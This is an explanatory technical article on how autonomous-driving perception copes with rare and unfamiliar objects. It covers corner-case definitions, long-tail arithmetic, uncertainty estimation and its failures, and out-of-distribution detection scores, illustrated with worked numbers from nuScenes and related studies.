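# Rare and unfamiliar events in autonomous driving perception: uncertainty, abstraction and detection

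## How a driving system perceives the road, and what counts as a rare event

Perception is the part of an automated driving system that turns sensor readings into a description of which objects are nearby, where they are and how they are moving. Almost every such system relies on machine learning. Engineers record road traffic, annotators mark the objects in the recordings, and training adjusts a neural network's parameters until its output matches the marks. The range and frequency of situations in those recordings is called the training distribution. Some road events rarely or never appear in it. Researchers study how a system copes with these rare events, whether it can detect that an input is unfamiliar, and what the vehicle should do then.

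Engineers often use the terms "edge case", "corner case", "anomaly" and "long tail" for the same thing, and sometimes for quite different things. Distinguishing the problems matters because more training images help with some and do little for others.

### From sensor to steering

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a chain of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. To sense the road, the cars that recorded the public dataset nuScenes in Boston and Singapore each carried six cameras, five radars and one lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025, *nuScenes Revisited*).

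Suppose a cyclist rides ahead of one of these cars. The cameras record colour and shape, the lidar returns points with measured positions, and the radar measures how fast the cyclist approaches or recedes. A detector draws a three-dimensional box around the cyclist (position, width, length, height, heading) and assigns it the class "bicycle". Tracking links the boxes from one moment to the next, so that the cyclist keeps a single identity. Motion prediction estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds, planning picks a path that avoids the cyclist, and low-level controllers steer and brake.

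The class label can affect every later stage. In nuScenes, moving bicycles average 4 metres per second and moving pedestrians 1.3. A prediction based on those averages would have a bicycle travel 12 metres in three seconds and a pedestrian about 4, and the planner would leave room accordingly.

### An object that is not on the list

Fong and colleagues define detection and tracking over "a set of predefined classes". The nuScenes annotators used 23 classes. For its detection benchmark, *nuScenes* (Caesar et al., 2020) merges similar classes and removes those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, leaving ten. The tracking benchmark drops three more, whose objects are mostly stationary. The "void" category includes animals, debris, ambulances, strollers and wheelchairs.

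If a person in a wheelchair takes the cyclist's place, the sensors still register the wheelchair, but the detector has only ten names for objects, and "wheelchair" is not one of them. A typical detector scores each candidate region against every name and outputs a box when the best score passes a threshold. If the wheelchair looks enough like a bicycle, the detector labels it a bicycle, and the prediction stage uses the wrong speed. If no score passes, the detector outputs no box, and that stretch of road appears empty to the planner. Training can directly cause this second failure. Detectors usually learn to suppress anything the annotations leave unmarked, so once developers delete the wheelchair label, every wheelchair in the recordings becomes an example of background.

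A system can fail in the same way on a listed class if its training data covers only some of the ways members of that class can look. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data apparently contained no rain and no construction zones, so it included few people in yellow raincoats or work vests.

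Some perception errors are more serious than others. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) argues that mistaking a child for an adult is better than missing the child, which seems right because a vehicle has to brake for either one.

Lengthening the list of classes a detector is trained on helps less than one might hope. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* naively retrained detectors on all the annotated classes, and average precision (a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects without raising false alarms) was only 0.1 for both children and strollers. The shortage of examples may explain these scores. Scale AI, the company that annotated nuScenes, lists 493,322 car boxes, while the *data card nuScenes* lists 2,066 for children, 1,072 for strollers and 503 for wheelchairs. These counts overstate the number of distinct objects because annotators boxed each object twice per second,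 so a wheelchair in view for ten seconds accounts for about twenty boxes.

Scarcity does not explain every low score, though. Caesar and colleagues report an average precision on bicycles of 1.1 for a lidar-based detector and 24.5 for a camera-based one, although both used the same annotated classes. The lidar detector's score rose to 30 when they counted only bicycles on roads and pavements, probably because bicycles elsewhere tend to be parked and half hidden.

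### Four situations that need separate names

The wheelchair is a rare event inside the training distribution, provided the developers keep its label. The network has had only a few examples to learn from, so its uncertainty comes from missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), which more examples would reduce.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point out that an aeroplane on the road is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model trained on Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street images, because Cityscapes contains no aeroplanes. An input is OOD when the training distribution does not contain it or makes it very improbable. The aeroplane is an example of semantic novelty, an unfamiliar kind of object in a familiar scene. Cityscapes also contains no bad weather, so an ordinary car in thick fog would be OOD by covariate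 shift, where the content is familiar but its appearance has changed.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which developers specify that the system should work, and their safety claims cover only those conditions. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for the European market. The sign is outside the ODD whether or not it appears in the training images. The ODD can exclude conditions that are common in the training data and include others that are rare there. A developer may forbid driving in rain despite having many recordings of it, while a European sign that appears in only a handful of images is inside the ODD even though the model may never have learned it. (Hodge and colleagues count that sign as OOD with respect to the model, a wider use of the term than the one adopted here.)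 They also describe a sign that the model fails to learn because of how the developers set up the training, so a perception failure does not necessarily mean there was too little data.

A situation can also be dangerous without being unfamiliar, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. Recordings of city traffic contain many pedestrians and parked cars, so the detector may recognise her the moment she appears, but she appears late. Schmidt and colleagues call this situation risky but known. They attribute the difficulty to the vehicle's behaviour, since it should already have slowed down beside the parked cars.

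### Corner cases, by example and by data

Automotive researchers first sorted corner cases by example. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into five levels by how hard they should be to detect in theory. The right-hand column below gives the counterpart that Schmidt and colleagues later proposed for each level.

| Level | Meaning | Examples | Counterpart in the 2025 scheme |
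|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Faulty or extreme image values | Dead pixels; glare at a tunnel exit | Covariate |
| Domain | A broad change of surroundings | Heavy snow; crossing from France to left-hand traffic in Britain | Covariate |
| Object | An unfamiliar thing | A bear in a residential street | Semantic |
| Scene | Known things in an odd place or number | A fallen tree on the road; a demonstration | Semantic if the model depends on location, otherwise none |
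| Scenario | A pattern that unfolds over time | A car cuts in without signalling | Partly outside perception |

Breitenstein and colleagues further divide the scenario level into risky, novel and anomalous scenarios. Risky scenarios are familiar but could end in a collision, such as overtaking a cyclist. Novel scenarios are unfamiliar but harmless, such as joining a motorway for the first time. Anomalous scenarios are both unfamiliar and dangerous, such as a person stepping out from behind a construction trailer. Their scheme covers only cameras. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) presents a version that includes lidar and radar counterparts and puts broken hardware and physical disturbances, such as dirt on the lens, on separate levels.

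The levels work well as a checklist for collecting test recordings but less well as a definition, because people chose the examples by what seems odd to a human driver. Breitenstein and colleagues class a major traffic jam as an anomaly. Schmidt and colleagues, whose first author also works at BMW, object that the automated driving systems BMW and Daimler already sell operate only in traffic jams. Similarly, the pedestrian behind the parked vehicle is anomalous in the 2021 scheme but known in the 2025 paper. Neither label can be right in general, because whether a scene is anomalous depends on the data a given model was trained on.

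Schmidt and colleagues therefore define a corner case by the data. Take a training set D, a sensor sample x (an image, say) and its label y. A new sample is a corner case if and only if

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0,

that is, if the pair has almost no probability under the distribution of the training data. The definition has two main forms:

- In a **semantic** corner case the label has near-zero probability, and so does the patch of the image that shows the object, while the image as a whole remains ordinary. The bear belongs here.
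- In a **covariate** corner case the whole image has near-zero probability, P_D(x) ≈ 0, while the label is familiar, P_D(y) > 0. Fog over a street of ordinary cars is the standard example.

Taken literally, the formula would count every new image as a rare event, because no two photographs match pixel for pixel and a new image therefore has zero probability under a finite list of training images. To apply the definition, an engineer has to estimate a smooth density from the training samples and choose a cut-off, and the definition specifies neither. Light fog is a borderline case. Schmidt and colleagues concede that the probability of a lightly fogged image is not close to zero.

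A corner case therefore stops being one as soon as developers add it to the training set. Whether something is a corner case depends on the dataset as well as the object, so a bear may be a corner case for one company's car but not for another's that has trained on bears. Developers can respond by collecting or simulating the missing samples, but they may consider the problem solved too early. A few bear pictures among millions raise a bear's probability above zero, yet the network may still have learned almost nothing about bears.

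Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, uses a wider definition that avoids this: an edge case is anything "under-represented (or entirely missing)" in the training data, however common people find it. Winter parkas are an edge case if the data was recorded in summer. He also warns that retraining on a case may not fix it, which means a situation may stop being a corner case without being solved. He cites a March 2026 *Wired* report on a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, though he acknowledges that this is speculation. In end-to-end learning, one network covers most of the chain from sensors to driving path, and engineers struggle to work out which data would correct a fault.

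### The long tail

Developers could collect rare events one by one if there were only a few kinds. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) uses simple arithmetic to show why the number of kinds matters more than the overall rate. His example is a vehicle that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and whose developers test it for a billion miles.

If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing will encounter each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers will fix them all. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the overall rate is the same, one surprise per million miles, but the same amount of testing will encounter only about 1% of the kinds. Fixing all of those would increase the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

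In that second world, a fleet of five thousand vehicles, each driving 200 miles a day, would cover a million miles daily and meet about one unsafe surprise every day. In 99 cases out of 100, the surprise would be of a kind that never appeared in testing. Events that are each rare but together common enough to matter are called the long tail. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a blog post by Koopman, concludes that a programme of driving, failing and fixing might never succeed against such a tail. The arithmetic does not show which world real roads resemble, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide.

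However, there is good reason to expect a great many kinds of rare event, because familiar things can combine into a novel case. Koopman's example uses a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any good training set contains. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the pedestrian is only resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The car must behave very differently in two scenes whose pixels differ little. A thousand ordinary elements form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Most of these combinations have no special meaning for a driver, but nobody can list in advance the ones that do.

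Such a case is also hard to place in the data-based scheme. The joint probability of the combination may be close to zero, which satisfies the general definition. But each object has a familiar label and the image as a whole looks normal, so neither the semantic nor the covariate form clearly fits.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the essential problem is rarity itself, rather than the shape of the tail. The driving environment has a vast number of variables, and most of the available data carry very little information about the events that matter. They trace the difficulty to how networks learn. At each training step the computer takes a batch of examples, works out for each one how the parameters should change (the gradient), and averages the results. If one frame in a million shows the critical event, a batch of a thousand frames will not include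 it 999 times in 1,000. The average is then a very noisy estimate of what the network should learn about that event.

Liu and Feng's theorem quantifies this noise. It assumes that ordinary frames contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the typical size of a gradient is the same for critical and ordinary frames. Averaging over the critical frames alone then gives the same expected gradient as averaging over all frames, but the average over all frames has a variance at least 10^r times as large, where r is minus the base-10 logarithm of the event's probability. For a one-in-a-million event, r is 6 and the factor is a million. Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth with rarity, but their measure of rarity is already a logarithm, so the factor is one divided by the probability.

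The assumptions suit the task for which Liu and Feng first developed the idea, which was training simulated traffic to provoke failures in a car under test. They suit perception less well, because a detector learns a good deal about cars and pedestrians from ordinary frames. Liu and Feng reply that the assumptions simplify the mathematics and need not hold strictly. For perception, the theorem is best read as an explanation of the mechanism, and their figures on imbalance are more direct evidence. They write that standard methods for rebalancing a dataset usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, while safety-critical perception often faces ratios above a million to 1. In nuScenes, cars outnumber wheelchairs by about 980 to 1, which is already near that limit, and objects the dataset doesn't annotate may be rarer still.

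## Why few training examples leave a model uncertain, and why it may not show it

A network trained on very few examples of wheelchairs has little basis for its answers about them. Engineers would like the network to output a measure of this uncertainty, so that the planner could slow the car or leave more room. Researchers have several statistically sound ways to compute one, but in practice the computed uncertainty is sometimes low for the kinds of objects with the least training data.

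### Missing examples and missing detail

Suppose a bear crosses a residential street on a clear day, and a car's camera captures a sharp image of it, but the car's network was trained on data that contains no bears. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of training examples is called epistemic uncertainty. In this case, a few thousand labelled images of bears would greatly reduce it.

Suppose it is raining at night, and drops on the lens blur a pedestrian into a smear that could equally be a cyclist. The training data already contains plenty of pedestrians in the rain, and adding another hundred thousand would not recover the lost detail. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the observation. The next frame or the lidar may help here, but with the bear they would only give the network a better picture of something it never learned. Both kinds of uncertainty can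 occur together. If the training data contains no rain, the smear is unfamiliar as well as ambiguous.

The most common definitions of uncertainty in computer vision come from *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), which describes epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data can explain away. Its models showed high aleatoric uncertainty at the edges of objects and for distant objects, and higher epistemic uncertainty for things that were rare in the training set, such as people in a collection of indoor photographs.

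### What the number of examples does

A simple counting model shows why few examples mean high epistemic uncertainty. Among all objects with the same appearance, such as a seated figure above two wheels, an unknown fraction belongs to each of K classes, such as bicycle, wheelchair or stroller. These K fractions add up to one. A Dirichlet distribution describes how plausible each possible set of fractions is, using one positive concentration parameter α_k per class. A natural starting point is to set every α_k to 1, which makes all sets of fractions equally plausible. Each labelled example then adds 1 to the parameter of its class.

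After N examples, of which n_k belong to class k, α_k is 1 + n_k and the parameters sum to K + N. The best estimate of a class's share is its parameter divided by that sum, which splits into two parts:

(1 + n_k) / (K + N) = n_k / (K + N) + [K / (K + N)] × (1/K).

The first part comes from the examples. The second is the uniform guess 1/K that the model started with, multiplied by the weight the guess still carries. That weight is the uncertainty:

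u = K / (α_1 + … + α_K) = K / (K + N).

*Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) defines u this way, and Schmidt and colleagues use the same ratio to look for unfamiliar objects in street images. With K = 10 classes, u is 1 when there are no examples, 10/24 (about 0.42) after 14 examples, and about 0.001 after 10,000. The first 14 examples therefore remove more uncertainty than all the later ones combined.

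u depends only on how much evidence there is, not on whether the evidence agrees or conflicts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) therefore treats whether one class dominates and whether the prediction is certain as separate questions. The table shows some cases for ten classes.

| Evidence | Estimated probabilities | u |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 for each class | 1 |
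| 14 pedestrians | Pedestrian 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 7 pedestrians, 7 cyclists | 0.33 each | 0.42 |
| 10,000 pedestrians | Pedestrian 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 pedestrians, 5,000 cyclists | 0.50 each | 0.001 |

The bear belongs in the top row and the smear on the lens in the bottom one. An engineer who looked only at the highest probability would see 0.33 in the third row and 0.50 in the last, and could not tell that more data would help in one case and not in the other. (Merging related classes raises the count, which is the reasoning behind falling back on a broader category.)

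### Networks that output their own counts

The counting model assumes that someone can say which training examples look like the object ahead, but nobody can do this for camera images because no two match. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) proposes training a network to output the counts. An evidential network replaces the usual last step, which produces probabilities, with a function that produces a non-negative amount of "evidence" for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives the Dirichlet parameters, and the formula then gives u, all in a single pass through the network. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) applies the method to a model that turns six camera images into an overhead map of the surroundings.

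These outputs are pseudo-counts, because the network learns to produce them rather than counting examples. They can differ from real counts because of the training objective. For an example of class c, the usual loss is ψ(S) − ψ(α_c), where S is the sum of the parameters and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. If there are ten classes and any evidence favours only the right one, the loss is 2.83 with no evidence, 0.48 with evidence of 14, and 0.0009 with evidence of 10,000. A network trained on fourteen wheelchairs can therefore reduce its loss on them by outputting evidence of 10,000 instead of 14.

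Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation*. Minimising the loss pushes the Dirichlet distribution towards a sharp peak, which makes the network overconfident. Designers usually add a penalty that pulls the distribution back towards uniform. According to *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), the training aims to assign little belief and high uncertainty to inputs without evidence. But the designers choose the strength of the penalty, so the pseudo-count partly reflects their choice. The penalty also acts only on images in the training set, none of which show bears.

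### Disagreement between networks

A Dirichlet distribution describes a range of plausible probabilities, and an ensemble gives a few samples from such a range. To build an ensemble, engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting values, then compare their predictions. The networks should agree when the data is enough to determine the answer, but may disagree when it isn't.

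Monte Carlo dropout imitates this with one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Engineers normally disable it once the network is in use, but here they keep it on and run the same image through many times, so each pass uses a slightly different network.

With either method, the standard calculation compares two entropies. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is: H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two classes. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, set out the decomposition:

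epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions.

The subtraction removes the doubt that every member shares. Consider two networks choosing between "pedestrian" and "cyclist":

- For the smear on the lens, both give 50% and 50%. The average is also 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's entropy is 1 bit too, so the epistemic part is 0 and all the uncertainty is aleatoric.
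- For an unfamiliar object, one network gives 99% pedestrian and the other 99% cyclist. The average is again 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's own entropy is only 0.08 bits. The epistemic part is 0.92 bits.

The same subtraction works on a Dirichlet distribution if each set of probabilities it allows is treated as an ensemble member. Like u, the resulting entropy difference falls towards zero as evidence accumulates, but it is on a different scale. With ten classes and no evidence, u is 1 and the entropy difference is about 0.54 bits.

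The method measures disagreement between networks, so it does not detect an error they share. If both networks assign a bear a 99% probability of being a pedestrian, the epistemic part of the formula is 0.

These methods are also slow, which has limited their use. *Bayesian SegNet* (Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla, 2015) needed 90 milliseconds per frame for ten dropout passes, compared with 35 for the ordinary network. Kendall and Gal used fifty passes and warned that this often makes a network fifty times slower when dropout is applied throughout it. Hardware has improved since then, but every extra pass still uses computing power that other tasks could use.

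### How a network can be ignorant and confident

Most classifiers turn their internal class scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the probabilities always add up to one across the listed classes. Suppose a bear gets a score of 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 each for "car" and "bicycle". Softmax gives "pedestrian" 91%. If the scores were −6, −9 and −9, the answer would still be 91%, because only the differences between scores count. The bear may resemble a pedestrian very little, and the probability is high anyway because it resembles a car even less. (Many detectors score each class separately, so all their scores can be low at once. But with no bears in the training set, nothing makes sure that the pedestrian score is low for a bear.)

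Even so, many systems still use low confidence as a warning sign. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a driving system that treats low-confidence predictions as possible unknown objects, then decides whether to query a model in the cloud. A bear that the system labels with 91% confidence would probably not trigger this process.

Confidence can even rise as inputs move further from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network computes straight-line functions joined at their edges. As a number α grows, almost any input multiplied by α eventually stays within one straight-line piece, where the gap between the highest class score and the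 others grows in proportion to α. If the gap between two classes equals α, the higher-scoring class has a probability of 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10, approaching 100% as α continues to grow.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be multiplied by ever larger numbers, and a bear in ordinary daylight is not far from the training data in the theorem's sense. The theorem does show that a ReLU network's confidence does not automatically fall with distance from the data. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training points, give nearly equal probabilities far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) shows that ReLU networks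 can have a similar guarantee if they are given an extra class whose probability dominates far from the data.

Class imbalance produces confident errors on rare objects even when the network has learned the class frequencies perfectly. Cars outnumber wheelchairs in nuScenes by about 980 to 1. If a blurry patch fits a car and a wheelchair equally well, Bayes' rule gives odds of 980 to 1 for "car", a confidence of 99.9%. If the patch fits a wheelchair ten times better, the odds are still 98 to 1 for "car", and they become even only when it fits a wheelchair 980 times better. These odds are correct for the recorded streets, and choosing the more probable class minimises the number of errors. That is a poor rule for a vehicle, because missing a wheelchair is far worse than braking for a car that isn't there.

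The fourth cause is that the network may discard the details that distinguish an unfamiliar object from a familiar one. Each layer keeps some information about the image and discards the rest, and training rewards keeping only what separates the listed classes. A network that distinguishes pedestrians from cars may keep "upright, narrow, moving slowly" and discard fur. A bear on its hind legs and a person in a thick coat can then end up with nearly the same internal features, so every later calculation, including any uncertainty estimate, gives nearly the same result for both. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue similarly that once a model that predicts how a traffic scene will unfold has lost a detail from its learned state, later risk scoring cannot reliably recover it. Their logic is hard to dispute, but the paper is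 conceptual and includes no experiments.

### What calibration can and cannot fix

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To check this, engineers sort test predictions into bins by confidence and count the correct ones in each. If the model is overconfident, they can rescale its scores, which is a standard remedy. Kendall and Gal found that modelling either kind of uncertainty, or both, improved calibration on their test sets.

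Calibration is usually averaged over all objects, however, so rare classes barely affect it. Suppose a detector assigns 99% confidence to 10,000 objects and gets 9,900 right. It is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level, but if ten of the objects are wheelchairs, all ten could be among the 100 errors. An engineer could check calibration for wheelchairs alone, but ten examples would give only a rough estimate.

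The problem is more basic for unfamiliar objects, such as bears, because the test set usually comes from the same recordings as the training set and doesn't contain them either. Hein and colleagues point out that the usual rescaling, which divides all the scores by a constant, cannot detect the inputs described in their theorem. Ma and colleagues write that better calibration cannot help a model detect a hazard it has no way to represent.

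### What experiments on road images found

Several experiments have tested whether the uncertainty estimates rise where training examples are few. Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla trained a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, on 367 street images from the CamVid dataset and tested it on 233 more. They averaged the dropout uncertainty over the pixels of each of the eleven classes and compared this average with how often the class occurred. Rare classes such as signs and cyclists had much higher uncertainty than sky and road. The uncertainty also helped predict errors. The network classified 86.7% of all pixels correctly, and 99.7% of the tenth it was most confident about.

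This comparison is only tentatively encouraging for rare events, because it cannot separate rarity from difficulty. Kendall and colleagues compare only eleven classes and report no correlation coefficient. Signs and cyclists are small and thin as well as rare. Uncertainty was high along the edges of objects, and most of a small object lies near its edges.

Kendall and Gal ran a cleaner test by varying the amount of training data directly. They trained on a quarter, half or all of the CamVid images and tested on CamVid or on NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs.

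| Training data | Test data | Epistemic (variance × 1,000) | Aleatoric (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 1.96 | 0.106 |
| Half of CamVid | CamVid | 1.66 | 0.156 |
| All of CamVid | CamVid | 1.36 | 0.111 |
| Quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | 10.9 | 0.247 |
| All of CamVid | NYUv2 | 11.8 | 0.264 |

As expected, epistemic uncertainty fell as the street data grew, and it was almost nine times higher indoors for the fully trained network. But four times the data reduced the estimate by only about 31%, whereas u in the counting model would drop to roughly a quarter once there are many examples. This comparison is loose because the two measures differ. Aleatoric uncertainty more than doubled on the unfamiliar data, from 0.111 to 0.264, although Kendall and Gal conclude that it does not increase. The estimates apparently don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty as cleanly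 as the definitions do. A living room is also an easy test because everything in the image differs from a street, whereas a bear changes only a small patch.

Later work is less reassuring. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Neural Network Latent Space Uncertainty*, a 2023 workshop paper by Arnez, Radermacher and Terrier, compared clean driving images from the WoodScape dataset with images from soiled lenses. The researchers ran each image through part of a segmentation network 32 times with a form of dropout and measured the entropy of the network's internal features. The soiled images formed separate groups, some with unusually high entropy and some with very low entropy. An alarm triggered only by high uncertainty would have missed the low-entropy groups.

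Arnez and colleagues then trained a small classifier to recognise both patterns. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a familiar one, was 0.946 (0.5 is guessing). A method that measured only the distance from ordinary features reached 0.769. But the classifier had 140 soiled images to learn from, and a vehicle encountering a bear for the first time would have no comparable examples. The test set had only 120 images and no unknown objects.

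Yu and colleagues ran a broader comparison of five methods, including ensembles, dropout and evidential networks, on three driving datasets with three network designs. Their networks tended to assign high epistemic uncertainty to familiar pixels near an unfamiliar object, which caused false alarms. They changed the evidential loss to put less weight on examples the network already classifies confidently, and added a term that weights training pixels by their uncertainty. These changes improved detection of unfamiliar pixels by an average of 4.8% over the next best method, measured by a score that combines precision and recall. This gain is useful, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar objects the network still misses.

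Rare classes remain a problem for accuracy too. *AD-SAM* (2025), which adapts a large general-purpose segmentation model to street scenes, reports 98% overlap with the correct labels for road and 95% for cars on Cityscapes, but lists extremely sparse classes as an open problem. *Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* (2026) tests whether an uncertainty estimate can help with such classes. It uses only the geometry of the training data, not the network, to estimate how familiar each point in a laser scan is, then adds the estimate to training as an extra input or as part of the loss. On four benchmarks of aerial and ground-level scans, mainly minority classes benefited. This is encouraging for rare events, but it shows that an outside estimate can improve training, not that a network's own uncertainty rises when it should.

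### When less data gives less disagreement

Fellaji and Pennerath tested the expectation that an ensemble disagrees more when it has less data. They trained ten networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Above about 1,000 images, disagreement fell as the data grew, as expected. Below that, the ensembles with the fewest images were less uncertain, not more. Their uncertainty was also about the same for right and wrong answers, so it was of little use for detecting errors.

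In a second experiment, Fellaji and Pennerath used simpler networks of different sizes, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. For large networks trained on little data, the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning that the unfamiliar images tended to get lower uncertainty than the familiar ones. The same happened with small networks trained on a lot of data, and the researchers could not explain it. A driving network that has seen a handful of wheelchairs is in a different position, because it has also trained on millions of other objects, but the rare-event problem still involves large networks with few examples of something.

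*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests that size has this effect because a large network may behave like an average of many smaller networks inside it. Two such averages resemble each other more than two individual small networks do, so they disagree less, even though neither has learned anything more about the unfamiliar input. Kirsch found this collapse in uncertainty in simple networks and modern vision models, and recovered some of the lost uncertainty by splitting a large network into different parts. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) restores the expected trends with a modified training loss for ensembles, but leaves open whether this works beyond simple networks.

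*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a theoretical result suggesting that the difficulty goes beyond network size. It constructs a case in which all the training data comes from one situation, the question concerns another, and nothing in the first bears on the second. In driving terms, the training data might show only streets without bears, while the question is about a street with a bear. If that question has two equally likely answers, the uncertainty is exactly 1 bit, and it stays at 1 bit after any number of bear-free recordings. One labelled bear reduces it to zero. Kendall and Gal's indoor figures fit this pattern, since uncertainty about living rooms rose slightly when the model trained on four times as many street images.

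Young also proves that ensemble disagreement need not follow the true uncertainty. If training leads every network to the same best prediction for the available data, disagreement falls to zero while the true uncertainty does not change. In Young's experiments, disagreement fell by a factor of about a thousand. If the networks instead fit a fixed dataset exactly, which is closer to how engineers train ordinary ensembles, the remaining disagreement comes from the random starting values. An engineer can then raise or lower it by changing a training setting, without any new information about rare objects such as bears. The proofs use idealised networks, so they show that this can happen but not how often it happens on the road.

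Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part of uncertainty that more data removes, but how much is removed depends on which data is collected. If one frame in a million shows a bear and the frames are independent, a fleet that records a million frames of ordinary driving still has a 37% chance of recording no bear. In Young's example, the expected uncertainty is then 0.37 bits, whereas deliberately filming one bear would remove all of it.

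## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A network's own uncertainty may stay low for an unfamiliar object such as a bear or a wheelchair, so developers often add a separate check. The check computes an out-of-distribution (OOD) score for each input, which should be higher the less the input resembles the training data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The scores that take the least computation reuse numbers that the classifier already outputs. Other methods compare the input's internal features with those of the training images, or train the network on pictures of out-of-place objects.

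### Scores from the class outputs

Logits are the raw class scores that softmax turns into probabilities. In the earlier example, the bear's logits were 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 each for "car" and "bicycle", which gave probabilities of 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%.

The usual starting point is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Subtracting it from one gives an OOD score:

1 − max p_k = 1 − 0.91 = 0.09.

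The entropy of the prediction, here 0.53 bits, also serves as an OOD score. Unlike MSP, which uses only the highest probability, entropy uses all of them. For example, probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have the same MSP score as 50%, 25% and 25%, which is 0.5, but the entropy is 1 bit for the first set and 1.5 bits for the second.

The energy score skips softmax and works directly on the logits z_k:

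E = −ln Σ e^(z_k) = −ln(54.6 + 2.7 + 2.7) = −4.09.

An input with large logits has strongly negative energy and so counts as familiar. The table also includes a pedestrian in plain view and a bear that resembles none of the three classes.

| Input | Logits | MSP score | Entropy (bits) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pedestrian | 9, 1, 1 | 0.0007 | 0.009 | −9.00 |
| Bear, somewhat like a pedestrian | 4, 1, 1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | −4.09 |
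| Bear, unlike any class | −6, −9, −9 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 5.91 |

Softmax gives the two bears the same probabilities, so MSP and entropy cannot distinguish them, but energy can. However, ordinary training does not control the overall level of the logits, since adding 10 to all three logits leaves the training loss unchanged. Energy therefore works only if familiar inputs happen to get larger logits than unfamiliar ones.

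### How researchers grade a score

Suppose a tiny lidar scan has ten points, two of which belong to an unknown object. Sorted by OOD score, the unknown points come first and fourth. Researchers usually report three measures:

- AUROC here compares 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of an unknown and a familiar point. The unknown point has the higher score in 14 of them, so AUROC is 87.5%.
- Average precision (AP) goes down the list and, at each unknown point, takes the share of points so far that are unknown. This gives 1/1 and 2/4, an average of 75%.
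- FPR95 sets the threshold low enough to catch 95% of unknown points, which here means both. Two of the eight familiar points then trigger false alarms, so FPR95 is 25%.

If the scan had 80 familiar points instead of eight, spread over the ranking in the same proportions, AUROC and FPR95 would not change. AP would fall to 55%, because 20 familiar points would rank above the second unknown one. AP therefore depends on how common unknown objects are in the test data, and they are far more common in a benchmark than on an ordinary road.

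*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores on lidar scans of real streets containing unfamiliar objects. The table shows AUROC for three lidar networks, all trained without any of these objects.

| Network | MSP | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3Former | 26.4% | 26.6% | 37.9% |
| LCPS-lidar | 78.8% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| Mask4Former3D | 79.4% | 78.4% | 70.8% |

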